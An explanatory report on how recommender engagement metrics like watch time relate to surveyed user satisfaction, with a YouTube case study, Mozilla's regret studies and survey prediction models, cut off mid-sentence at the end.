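# When recommender engagement metrics tracked user-reported satisfaction

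## What are engagement and satisfaction, and how is the link between them measured?

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs or posts to show each person who opens a service. Recommenders fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix and supply nearly everything that people watch on TikTok. They learn mainly from behaviour, such as what users clicked, how long they watched and whether they returned. The companies also survey small samples of users, asking whether a particular video was worth their time or how satisfied they are with the service as a whole. The software mostly maximizes the behavioural measures because there is far more behavioural data than survey data. How well this serves users depends on how closely their behaviour matches the satisfaction they would report if asked, and that has varied between services and between design changes.

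### How a recommender orders items

X (formerly Twitter) has published code and documentation for its main feed, which makes it a convenient example even though most of its items are short texts. In the version that X (2026) describes, the system starts by collecting candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a search over all posts: one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the search keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A larger model then predicts, for each remaining candidate, the probability of fifteen different actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read and a complaint to the moderators. A weighted sum of these predictions gives the ranking score:

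ranking score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. After adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the screen, the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first.

The weights matter a great deal. X's documentation of January 2026 left their values out, as PPC Land noted in *X's algorithm source code drops*, but Twitter had published a set in 2023. Taken at face value, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply as much as 27 retweets. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, and another has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With a retweet worth 1, and leaving all other actions aside, the former scores 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077 and the latter 0.01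 + 0.27 = 0.28. The post that far fewer readers would like goes on top. (Those weights are history by now. Platforms adjust them often, and Twitter had already changed its file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*.)

Video services use the same kind of sum with other predictions, such as how many minutes a viewer will watch. A prediction of how the viewer would answer a survey can be another term. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at a workshop said they already used surveys about individual items.

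### What engagement records and what it leaves out

The workshop sorted platform metrics into six classes, and four of them bear on satisfaction.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | A viewer plays six minutes of a video, or likes it |
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back or keep subscribing | The viewer opens the app again the next day |
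| Item-level survey | An answer about one particular video, song or post, from a sample of users | "What did you think of this video?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about the service as a whole, or about the user's general state | A rating of today's experience on YouTube |

Watch time, the form of engagement that comes up most in this report, is how long a user plays a video, or all videos in a period. Stated satisfaction is a user's answer when asked how satisfied they were. Behaviour doesn't count as stated satisfaction, even if it suggests how satisfied the user was. When a company optimizes watch time because satisfaction is harder to measure, it is using watch time as a proxy for satisfaction.

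The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that companies optimize engagement because their broader goals can't guide the choice of each post. A company may want revenue, or happy users who return, but nobody can trace the long-run effect of showing one person one post. Engagement can be measured for every post, including one the user scrolls past, which has a watch time of zero, while survey answers exist for only a small fraction of views. Optimizing engagement also helps retain users. Several platforms told a workshop that they had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users spent much less time on the service and returned less. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of optimizing engagement, because the normal feed's ranking also included terms for content quality.

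Engagement metrics don't record why a user acted. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a photograph of a celebrity at the Grammys, where the like could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. Activity can also rise because a service has got worse. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, describes an experiment in which Bing deliberately degraded its search results. Users worked harder at rewriting their queries, and gradually came back less often.

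Temptation is a subtler problem, because it can keep users engaged with items they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the bowl goes away. Their model splits each user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self knows what the user wants, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and with probability p it takes the next one regardless. If p is zero, the average session is 1/(1 − q) items long, and longer sessions do mean happier users. If p is above zero, the session gains an average of p/(1 − p) more items that the user did not want.

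For example, suppose q is 0.9, so that the user wants ten items on average, and each wanted item is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes. At p = 0.5, the average session has 11 items and a net value of 4. At p = 0.8, it has 14 items and a net value of 1. If the platform had instead reached 14 items by offering more that the user wanted (13 wanted, one unwanted), the net value would have been 5.5. Session length alone can't distinguish these two cases. At p = 0.9, the average session would have 19 items and a net value of −4. A user who foresees this stops opening the app, which is the model's explanation for why some heavy users suddenly quit.

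This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it as a means of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Watch time may be a fair sign of satisfaction when nobody acts on it, but a recommender uses it every time it orders a page, so there is reason to ask whether satisfaction suffers.

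### Across items, across users, across changes

The claim that watch time correlates with satisfaction can describe any of three different sets of data, and writers can easily quote a finding from one as evidence about another.

In a correlation across items, each data point is a video, and all the ratings come from the same person. A positive correlation means that this person tends to give higher ratings to the videos they watch for longer. In a correlation across users, each point is a person, and the correlation shows whether people who watch more also tend to be more satisfied. In a correlation across changes, each point is an A/B test, an experiment in which a platform gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. Each test measures how much the change moved watch time and survey scores, and the correlation shows whether changes that raise watch time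 also tend to raise the scores.

Correlations across users are the least reliable guide to what a platform should do, because people differ in many ways at once. Someone with free evenings may watch more and also like the service more without either causing the other. Participants in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues gave free time as a reason why active users tend to stay, and those from media platforms doubted that anyone could fully remove such confounding. They had an example in a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied the amount of advertising. Researchers compared the experimental results with estimates from a range of statistical methods applied to observational data. The estimates were often inaccurate and sometimes had the wrong sign.

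A correlation across items isn't distorted by differences between people, but it can still mislead. In an invented example, a user watches three videos for 2, 6 and 10 minutes and rates them 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2 stars. The platform then switches on autoplay, which starts the next clip without a tap. This adds two minutes to each video's watch time and annoys the user enough to lower each rating by 0.3 stars.

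| | Minutes before | Rating before | Minutes with autoplay | Rating with autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 2 | 3.0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Video B | 6 | 3.6 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Video C | 10 | 4.2 | 12 | 3.9 |
| Average | 6 | 3.6 | 8 | 3.3 |

Before the change, each extra minute goes with an extra 0.15 stars. An analyst relying on that relationship would expect two more minutes to raise ratings by 0.3 stars, but ratings fell by 0.3. The correlation across items doesn't reveal this drop, because it is 1 both before and after autoplay, and still 0.83 when all six points are pooled. Only a comparison between users with autoplay and users without it shows the loss.

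Watch time is still a good guide for ordering these three videos, with the best-liked one on top both times, but it fails as a guide to whether the platform should keep autoplay. The second use matters most for optimization, because a recommender and the app around it develop through many such decisions. Sigerson and colleagues put the number of experiments at large platforms between 10,000 and more than 100,000 a year, and the companies decide what to launch partly on short-run metrics. If changes that raise watch time tend to lower satisfaction, the losses can add up over many launches while every correlation across items stays positive.

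Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which someone changes the measure by means other than advancing the goal. Netflix researchers Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that clicks may correlate with conversions (purchases or sign-ups) in ordinary data, while a change that adds clickbait can reduce conversions. A participant in the workshop on long-term evaluation described a platform that finds from past tests that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sends a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 engagement, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement.

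So the correlation across changes is the one to look for. It is also the hardest to estimate. Each A/B test yields a true effect plus noise, and the noise in one measure is related to the noise in the other: if chance puts a few more enthusiasts in the test group, watch time and satisfaction both look higher even when the change did nothing. For a series of tests with n users each, half of them in the test group, and the same spread between users throughout, Bibaut and colleagues show that on average

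observed covariance of effects = true covariance of effects + (4/n) × covariance across users.

The confounded relation across users therefore biases the estimate for changes, especially in small tests. In a plot of 96 comparisons at Netflix between one short-term and one long-term metric, both unnamed, the fitted slope was about 50% steeper when each test was cut down to one million users than with 15 million. The bias is much larger with only a few thousand survey answers per test.

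Survey scores are also difficult to use because they barely move. Participants in the 2024 workshop agreed that most ranking changes shift users' satisfaction with the platform too little for a test to detect reliably. Under the textbook formula for sample sizes, a platform needs about 157,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Companies therefore favour measures that respond quickly, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy was in short experiments, the less well it picked up movements in the long-term goal. When a company announces that a change raised watch time and left satisfaction flat, the flat result means little unless the company also states how small a drop it could have detected.

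### What a weak correlation can still deliver

For choosing among existing videos, on the other hand, even a weak correlation is worth having. Suppose that watch time and satisfaction both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that a straight line relates them, and that their correlation across items is r. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A video that lies w above average in watch time then lies, in expectation, r × w above average in satisfaction. The top 1% of a normal distribution has a mean of 2.67, so a platform that picks the top 1% by watch time raises satisfaction by

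r × 2.67 standard deviations,

which is 0.53 for r = 0.2 and 1.33 for r = 0.5. Picking directly by satisfaction would have gained the full 2.67.

A gain of 0.53 corresponds to about the 70th percentile of all videos, and a gain of 1.33 to about the 91st. Strict selection therefore makes up for a poor measure on average, even though watch time accounts for only 4% of the variance in satisfaction at a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, roughly three in ten of the chosen videos would still satisfy users less than the average video does. The value is realistic for at least one kind of proxy, since a platform in the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between its models' predictions of survey answers and the answers users gave.

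The gap between 2.67 and 0.53 is what Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise, and this happens with any imperfect measure. Under the assumptions above, selecting for noise reduces the gain but never turns it into a loss.

However, this reasoning assumes that the relationship between engagement and satisfaction stays linear at the highest levels of engagement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the simple case where the proxy (here, engagement) equals the goal (satisfaction) plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, they do very little harm. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the top values of the proxy. Watch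 time plausibly contains such errors, since a viewer who falls asleep during a playlist can add hours of playback. Selecting the top 1% by watch time would then pick out sessions with sleeping viewers.

An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found a hint of such a bend. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, users rated a smaller share "good for the world" and a larger share "bad for the world" than among posts in general. This shows that the risk is real but doesn't settle the question for video, because reach across a platform differs from one person's watch time, and a post can be bad for the world and still satisfy the person who reads it. A recommender shows a handful of items from a very large pool, so it always works at the extreme. To find out whether its line bends, a platform has to survey users about the items at the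 top of their rankings, because a correlation over the whole catalogue mostly reflects videos that hardly anyone would have seen.

### What a survey answer establishes

So far, this report has used the survey score to stand for satisfaction. A four-star answer shows only that one person, at one moment, chose four stars from the options on the screen. It still provides more information than a click, because the person judged the video. Surveys can also sample users more broadly, because a platform can show them at random, whereas a small share of users produces most likes and comments. The users who choose to answer may still not be representative.

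Users' ratings depend on how the question is worded. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get anything other than a four or a five on a five-point scale, and noted that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has dealt with this by using a survey with more positive options, ranging from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". An average of 4.3 may therefore reflect the scale as much as the video, and averages from differently worded surveys are not comparable.

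Companies sometimes choose a survey question's wording for the results it produces. Several platforms told the workshop that they had tried questions until they found ones whose answers correlated with their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its measures of misinformation. When a question was selected to agree with a quality score, their agreement is weaker evidence that either one is valid.

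An item-level answer, such as a star rating, also doesn't compare the item with whatever the user would otherwise have done with the time. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, an item benefits the user only if it is worth more than that alternative. A person can give four stars to each of twelve videos and still regret spending the evening on them. A user-level survey can catch that regret, but scores from such surveys hardly move in experiments.

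Platforms can check survey answers against retention. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said that predictions from at least one of their item-level surveys correlated with long-term retention, while predictions from others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. How useful the check is depends on why people return. The model with two selves assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app, which would make returning a better sign of value than staying. That assumption fails for someone who opens the app out of habit while waiting for a bus.

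## What happened when YouTube ranked by watch time and then by surveyed satisfaction?

In 2012, YouTube's recommender switched from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for watch time, and by January 2017 YouTube had added predictions of how viewers would rate a video in a survey. Most public information about the effects comes from employees, especially Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who spent more than a decade on the system. They have explained the reasons for the changes in much more detail than the results.

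### From clicks to watch time

Goodrow told the history in a September 2021 post on YouTube's blog. In 2008 the service ranked videos by popularity on one trending page, and not many people watched them. Personal recommendations worked better, but in 2011 his team learned that a click didn't mean anyone had watched the video. In his example, a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video that appears from its thumbnail to contain footage, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer keeps trying videos until one contains the match. If that takes five clicks, a recommender that counts clicks records five times as much success as if the footage had come up first. Bing's degraded search results had raised activity in the same way.

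Goodrow joined YouTube in February 2011. That September he emailed its leaders to propose watch time as the goal, all other things being equal. He needed six months to win the argument, according to the blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). The new recommender launched in March 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%.

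A drop of that size shows that ranking by clicks and ranking by watch time had often favored different videos, but it doesn't show that viewers were happier. Goodrow wrote that the company believed the change would give viewers more value, but he reported no survey from that time. He also didn't say how total watch time changed. With a fifth fewer views, the average view would have had to last 25% longer to keep the total the same.

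Some video makers lost out badly. One complained to Goodrow that he had quit his job to make the kind of videos YouTube now ranked low. Goodrow, who told the story in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, said the man's videos were misleading. The article also notes that longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements, so YouTube had a financial reason to prefer watch time whether or not viewers liked the result.

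In the fall of 2012, YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, as the journalist Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. The target was ten times YouTube's daily viewing at the time and about a fifth of all the time people spent watching television. YouTube reached it in October 2016. For those four years, YouTube optimized its recommender for watch time and also judged its own success by it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure is most likely to stop tracking what it stands for when it is used as a target in this way.

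### Why and how YouTube asked viewers

In AI Podcast Clips' interview *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, Goodrow illustrated the weakness of watch time with his own habit of clicking through television channels late at night. If asked the next day whether he was glad he had watched, he would say he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self chooses this kind of viewing, and viewing hours alone don't distinguish it from what the reflective self would choose.

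Jim McFadden, an engineer who had been at YouTube since 2011, had the same worry about the site itself. He thought too many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials were a waste. He also watched a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace that he thought was really good, and realized that nothing YouTube recorded showed how much he had liked it. McFadden and Goodrow told Reuters this for a November 2017 report, which Arab News carried and which first made the survey measure public.

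By then YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users, although Reuters gave no figure for how many answered. One version asked users to rate a video from the past week as "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". The system then promoted videos that it predicted a user would rank among the best they had recently watched. At the same time, YouTube gave less weight to thumbs up and thumbs down, because people use those buttons with different intentions.

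YouTube had changed the survey's wording by the time of Goodrow's 2021 post. Viewers then rated a video from one to five stars, and YouTube asked for a reason if they gave one, two, four or five, for example whether the video had been inspirational or meaningful. The change affects comparisons of satisfaction over time. With the earlier option "about average", viewers are likely to judge a video against others, so if everything on a user's home page became slightly worse together, the answers might not change. With stars, viewers choose their own standard. YouTube has also used a third, more positive scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding".

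YouTube uses the star ratings to calculate valued watch time, which is the time spent on videos that the viewer rates four or five out of five. A model fills in the ratings that viewers never gave. The invented autoplay example shows what this metric adds, if we treat each average rating as if it came from one viewer. Before autoplay, only video C had more than four stars, so valued watch time was 10 minutes out of 18. With autoplay, video C fell to 3.9 stars and valued watch time fell to zero, but total watch time rose to 24 minutes, so a team that looked only at the total would have seen an improvement.

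Valued watch time still favours long videos among those that people like. A three-minute video on fixing a tap that earns five stars counts for three minutes, while an hour-long podcast that earns four stars counts for sixty. Minutes spent on badly rated videos also aren't subtracted from the total. A change that adds ten minutes of four-star viewing and an hour of two-star viewing therefore raises valued watch time, even though the viewer may regret the evening as a whole. The posts and interviews don't explain how YouTube balances valued watch time against ordinary watch time.

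Sources date YouTube's turn to satisfaction to 2015, 2016 or 2017, and the company's statements attach these years to different events. In 2015 YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, but Goodrow's post doesn't connect this with the surveys. According to a spokeswoman cited in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Reuters dated the feature that used predicted survey answers to January 2017. The 2016 and 2017 dates are consistent if YouTube built the system during 2016 and put it into full use the following January. The surveys must have started earlier, since a model needs answers to learn from, but Goodrow's post gives no starting year.

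YouTube added the survey measure alongside watch time about three months after meeting its billion-hour goal. Reuters wrote in November 2017 that maximizing viewing time was still the company's chief goal.

### The demotion of tabloid videos

YouTube's best public example of quality and watch time rising together comes from 2015, when Goodrow's team noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and made the recommender show them less, without removing them from the site. According to Goodrow, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, relative to having no limits. YouTube reached a billion hours a day the following year, and 0.5% of that would be five million hours daily. The rise is surprising because a recommender that favours watch time puts videos on home pages when it predicts that people will watch them, so one would expect demoting them to reduce watch time.

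Doerr's book reports that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. It then recovered and ended higher than before. A company that ran the test for only three weeks and launched only changes that raised watch time would have kept the tabloid videos.

How long would have been long enough? Suppose that both accounts describe the same test, that the 0.5% gain is the level watch time had reached after eleven weeks, and that the effect moved in a straight line. Then

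effect in week t = −0.875% + 0.125% × t.

The effect reaches zero in week 7, but the average over the whole test so far doesn't break even until week 14, because it still includes the early losses. The real curve was surely not a straight line, but the calculation shows that the answer depends both on how long the test runs and on whether a team looks at the latest week or the average so far. A few weeks can be too short for either reading.

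The delay makes sense if the gain came through retention. Viewers who used to click on lurid videos would watch less at once and need time to find something else they liked. Others may have found the home page off-putting and only gradually started to visit more. The recommender would also have to learn from what people watched after the tabloid videos were gone. These explanations are guesses, because Goodrow didn't say how much of the gain came from longer visits and how much from more frequent ones.

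The evidence is well known but thin. Goodrow didn't give the number of users or a margin of error. His phrase "relative to when we didn't place any limits" could mean a comparison with a random group of users who still saw the tabloid videos, or with an earlier period. Doerr's three-week figure suggests an experiment. If the comparison was with an earlier period, seasonal changes could explain a difference of half a percent. YouTube also chose which of its very many experiments to talk about.

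Most importantly, neither figure is a survey result. YouTube judged that the tabloid videos were poor, and watch time went up when people saw fewer of them. It is reasonable to infer that viewers were more satisfied, and the company may well have had survey scores to support this, but it didn't publish any. The case supports the narrower claim that watch time after a few months can be a better guide to quality than watch time after a few weeks.

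### "Quality watch time" and later statements

Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced two more internal metrics within the past two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. Their anonymous sources said that both metrics also influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers. The company had not yet decided how quality watch time would work, and it declined to comment on either metric.

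This may well be a different measure from valued watch time, though it sounds like an early name for it. Valued watch time is determined by viewers' star ratings. According to Bergen and Shaw, the new metrics were meant, after a series of scandals, to reward videos that advertisers and the wider public would find acceptable. A conspiracy video with devoted fans would get high star ratings even though most of the public would find it unacceptable.

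More recently, YouTube has described surveys as one of many signals. The June 2026 version of its *Recommendations* page lists satisfaction surveys beside viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's head of growth and discovery, said in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025) that the aim was to learn both what viewers do and how they "feel about the time they're spending".

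He went further in a September 2026 interview, which PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* summarizes: "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value." His example of time without value was a viewer who stays with a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. YouTube's stated objective was now long-term value to the user, which it measures by whether people return and whether they feel the platform delivered. Beaupré said the weights given to different metrics vary by person and by moment. For example, watch time may be more informative on a television, and a like or dislike more informative on a phone, where pressing the button is easier.

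Surveys also reveal problems that watch time doesn't. Viewers told YouTube that they saw the same recommendations too often, and the company tested a rule that would stop recommending a video to someone after eight showings. The rule had a drawback, since people sometimes watch a video at a later showing. In one case, the team checked the logs of a viewer who seemed to have missed a channel's recent uploads and found that YouTube had recommended those uploads 19 times without the viewer noticing.

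Beaupré's remarks on the desktop home page, however, suggest that YouTube could still reject a change for reducing watch time, even while using surveys to help rank individual videos. YouTube had redesigned the page about two years earlier with fewer, larger thumbnails. He said that viewing of long videos increased, and that the company would not have launched the redesign if viewership had fallen. That was one decision about one page, so it may not reflect a general rule. But if YouTube applied the same condition to every launch, the tabloid demotion would not have met it at three weeks.

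### What YouTube has published about the correlation

These statements describe how watch time relates to value, but none gives a correlation between watch time and survey answers. Goodrow said in the podcast interview that time spent watching is related to the value people get from a video. In his 2021 post, he wrote that if a tennis fan watches 20 minutes of highlights and a few seconds of match analysis, YouTube can safely assume that the fan found the highlights more valuable. On a page archived in January 2022, YouTube wrote more cautiously that longer watch time "suggests" more value.

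These claims are plausible as claims about a correlation across items. The tennis example is an easy one, though, because a viewer who leaves after a few seconds has clearly rejected the video. It's much harder to know whether someone who watched for 20 minutes liked a video better than someone who watched for 12, and Goodrow's late-night television is one of these harder cases.

YouTube's use of surveys suggests that the correlation between watch time and satisfaction is well short of perfect. If watch time reliably predicted star ratings, YouTube would gain nothing by surveying many viewers and training a model on their answers. But this doesn't show how weak the correlation is, or whether changes that raise watch time also tend to raise ratings.

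YouTube has the data to answer the second question. Goodrow said that the company A/B tests just about every change before making it, and that his team looks at whether viewers dismiss fewer recommendations and give more videos five stars. Beaupré said hundreds of experiments are running at any time. Those that record both watch time and satisfaction could show how closely the two move together across changes, but YouTube hasn't published that correlation. The public has the tabloid case instead, without the ratings. PPC Land pointed out that the 2026 interview came with no supporting data or published methodology, and that the interviewer was also a YouTube employee. Reuters reported in 2017 that the company released no satisfaction data about individual videos.

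Users' behaviour doesn't always show what they want to watch. When YouTube asked some users why they had subscribed to channels if they didn't want more of the videos, one said he just wanted to give the video maker a kind of high five. Treating his subscription as a request for more would have led to recommendations he didn't want.

### Satisfied viewers of false videos

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not stop YouTube from recommending false videos that users like, as its executives conceded from the start. In 2017 they acknowledged that if a user ranks a video calling the moon landing a hoax among the best of the week, the system will recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow told Reuters that he would love it if the satisfaction measure pushed such videos down, but that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". In 2021 he made the same point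 about videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

In his post, he also reassures readers that "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the site's rules without doing so, satisfies only a very small portion of viewers, according to YouTube's surveys. Flat-earth videos outnumber round-earth videos on YouTube but get far fewer views on average. This reassurance seems to contradict the previous point, but both can be true because they concern different groups. Suppose 2% of all viewers are believers who would give a flat-earth video five stars, and the other 98% would give it one. The average across everyone would be 1.08 stars. But YouTube asks people about videos they have watched, and most people who watch this one are believers. If they make up 90% of its audience, the average rating is 4.6.

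A personalized recommender acts on the rating it predicts for each person, and for a believer that rating is close to five. Everyone else's low opinion of the video keeps it off their home pages but not off the believer's. For most topics, this is what a recommender should do. Beaupré defended the principle in 2026, saying that other people's dislike of a video shouldn't prevent him from seeing it if he likes it.

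Critics raised the same issue about the 2019 metrics. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that a score based only on viewer feedback assumes that people who watch extremist content will rate it badly. She gave the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Bergen and Shaw also described the reverse problem, in which crowds coordinate dislikes and negative survey answers to punish a video or its creator.

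YouTube's solution was to have trained evaluators, rather than viewers, rate videos for accuracy and potential harm. A model extends their ratings to the whole site, and the recommender demotes videos the model classifies as borderline. Goodrow wrote that these judgments can overrule clicks, watch time and surveys. After the demotion began in 2019, watch time in the United States from recommendations of borderline videos on channels the viewer didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. He gave no figure for total watch time, so it's impossible to tell whether YouTube made up any overall loss, as it reportedly did after the tabloid demotion.

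The surveys measure whether a viewer liked a video, and believers do like these videos, so the episode does not mean that the surveys failed. But high stated satisfaction does not show whether a video is accurate or how it affects other people, so YouTube had to address those separately.

### Mozilla's studies of regret and user controls

The largest outside challenge to YouTube's account came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and a frequent critic of Google. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report videos they wished they hadn't seen. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers reported 3,362 videos, most often for misinformation, violent or graphic content, hate speech and spam.

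The main finding was that 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. Taken alone, this is weak evidence against the recommender. YouTube said that recommendations accounted for about 70% of watch time, so we would expect roughly this share if people regretted recommended videos no more often than others. Creator Handbook's *New study shows potential flaw with YouTube's algorithm* reports that the journalist Casey Newton made this objection.

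Mozilla's comparison of rates is more informative. Volunteers reported regretting 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla called this 40% higher (the rounded rates give 45%). But as Hackett (2021) observed in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, people who search have already decided what to watch, so one would expect them to regret fewer videos even if the recommender were excellent. A better test would compare two recommenders on the same users, and only YouTube can run it.

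Mozilla also found that regretted videos had gained a median of 5,794 views per day, compared with 3,312 for other videos that the volunteers had watched just before. This hints that popularity and regret can be correlated across videos. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for the age of the videos. Newer videos tend to have more views per day because many videos get most of their views soon after release. Reports about elections and the pandemic may well have involved newer videos.

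YouTube replied that, according to its internal data, users were happy with its recommendations, and it questioned Mozilla's unclear definition of regret. A spokesperson also told Hackett that the company had made more than 30 changes in the past year to reduce recommendations of harmful content. The two sides' claims are compatible, because a rate of 13.9 in 10,000 is about one video in 720, which would barely change an average rating. Nearly 1,700 people filed all the reports, so more than 95% of the volunteers reported nothing. Some must have been content and others must have forgotten about the extension, but the data don't distinguish between them.

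The study also reveals little about the regret that had prompted YouTube's surveys. Someone who spends three dull hours on comedy clips has no single video to report. The volunteers mostly reported videos that alarmed or disgusted them, although Mozilla's research assistants estimated that only 12.2% of the reported videos either didn't belong on YouTube or shouldn't have been recommended under the site's own rules. The studies and the surveys therefore cover different kinds of dissatisfaction, and a low rate of one is no evidence about the other.

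One of Mozilla's comparisons offers some support for YouTube's demotion of borderline content, because volunteers reported regrets at a lower rate where the demotion had been in place longer. Volunteers in English-speaking countries reported 11.0 regrets per 10,000 videos, compared with 17.5 in countries where English isn't the main language. YouTube introduced the demotion first in the United States and other English-speaking countries, and had extended it to all its markets by March 2021, near the end of Mozilla's data collection. Mozilla cautions that cultural differences in reporting or internet use could also explain the gap.

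A second Mozilla study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), tested whether viewers can correct the recommender. It used data from 22,722 volunteers, who had again chosen to install an extension and so don't represent all users. Pressing "dislike" prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" only 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, according to Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. Many survey respondents felt that the controls made no difference.

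According to 9to5Google, YouTube objected that Mozilla hadn't considered how YouTube's systems work. YouTube said its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is partly fair, since Mozilla counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the user had rejected, and a tennis fan who dislikes one video's commentary may still want to watch tennis. It applies less well to people who repeatedly pressed the buttons to get rid of a subject and kept seeing it.

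The study suggests that telling YouTube about one's dissatisfaction had a limited effect on later recommendations, at least in 2022. Removing a video from the history, which deletes a record of behaviour, worked better than saying that one disliked it. Because the study tested buttons, it can't show how much a survey answer changes what a viewer sees. In June 2026, according to PPC Land, YouTube replaced one of those buttons, dislike, with a heart on Shorts, its feed of short videos.

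## How do a few survey answers become a satisfaction score for every video?

YouTube's star ratings cover a tiny fraction of what people watch, and a survey prediction model estimates the rest. The model learns from the answers a platform receives to predict how every user would answer about every item. Google researchers have described how to build and use such a model in a series of papers since 2019. The platform surveys users about a sample of what they watched, trains the model on most of the answers and tests it on the others. It then adds the model's predictions to the ranking score and runs an A/B test to see whether survey results improve. Meta, Kuaishou and TikTok have built similar systems.

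Some of the Google papers name YouTube. Others refer only to a large commercial platform, though the surveys they describe closely resemble YouTube's.

### Asking about a sample of views

Software picks a video from a user's recent watch history and prompts the user to rate it, for example from one to five stars. Each survey adds one row to a table, recording the user, the video, circumstances such as the device and the time of day, and the answer if the user gave one.

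Most users don't answer satisfaction surveys. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a platform that sent surveys uniformly to all users, who answered only about 2% of them. If a platform with that response rate surveys one view in 100, it gets one answer for every 5,000 views. It can't easily make up for this by surveying more often, because surveys interrupt people's viewing.

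Users are also asked only about videos they have watched, so the table contains nothing about videos they scrolled past or were never shown. The model still has to score those videos, and its predictions are likely to be worst for the ones that differ most from anything users have rated. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Instagram has named this kind of extrapolation as a challenge in scaling up survey results.

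### Training a model on the answers

The answered rows are the training data. In the 2020 model, each row describes the user (recent activity, favourite topics, location), the video (topic, age, popularity) and the context. A neural network turns this description into one output, which can be a predicted star rating or the probability that the user would be satisfied. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make the total error as small as possible:

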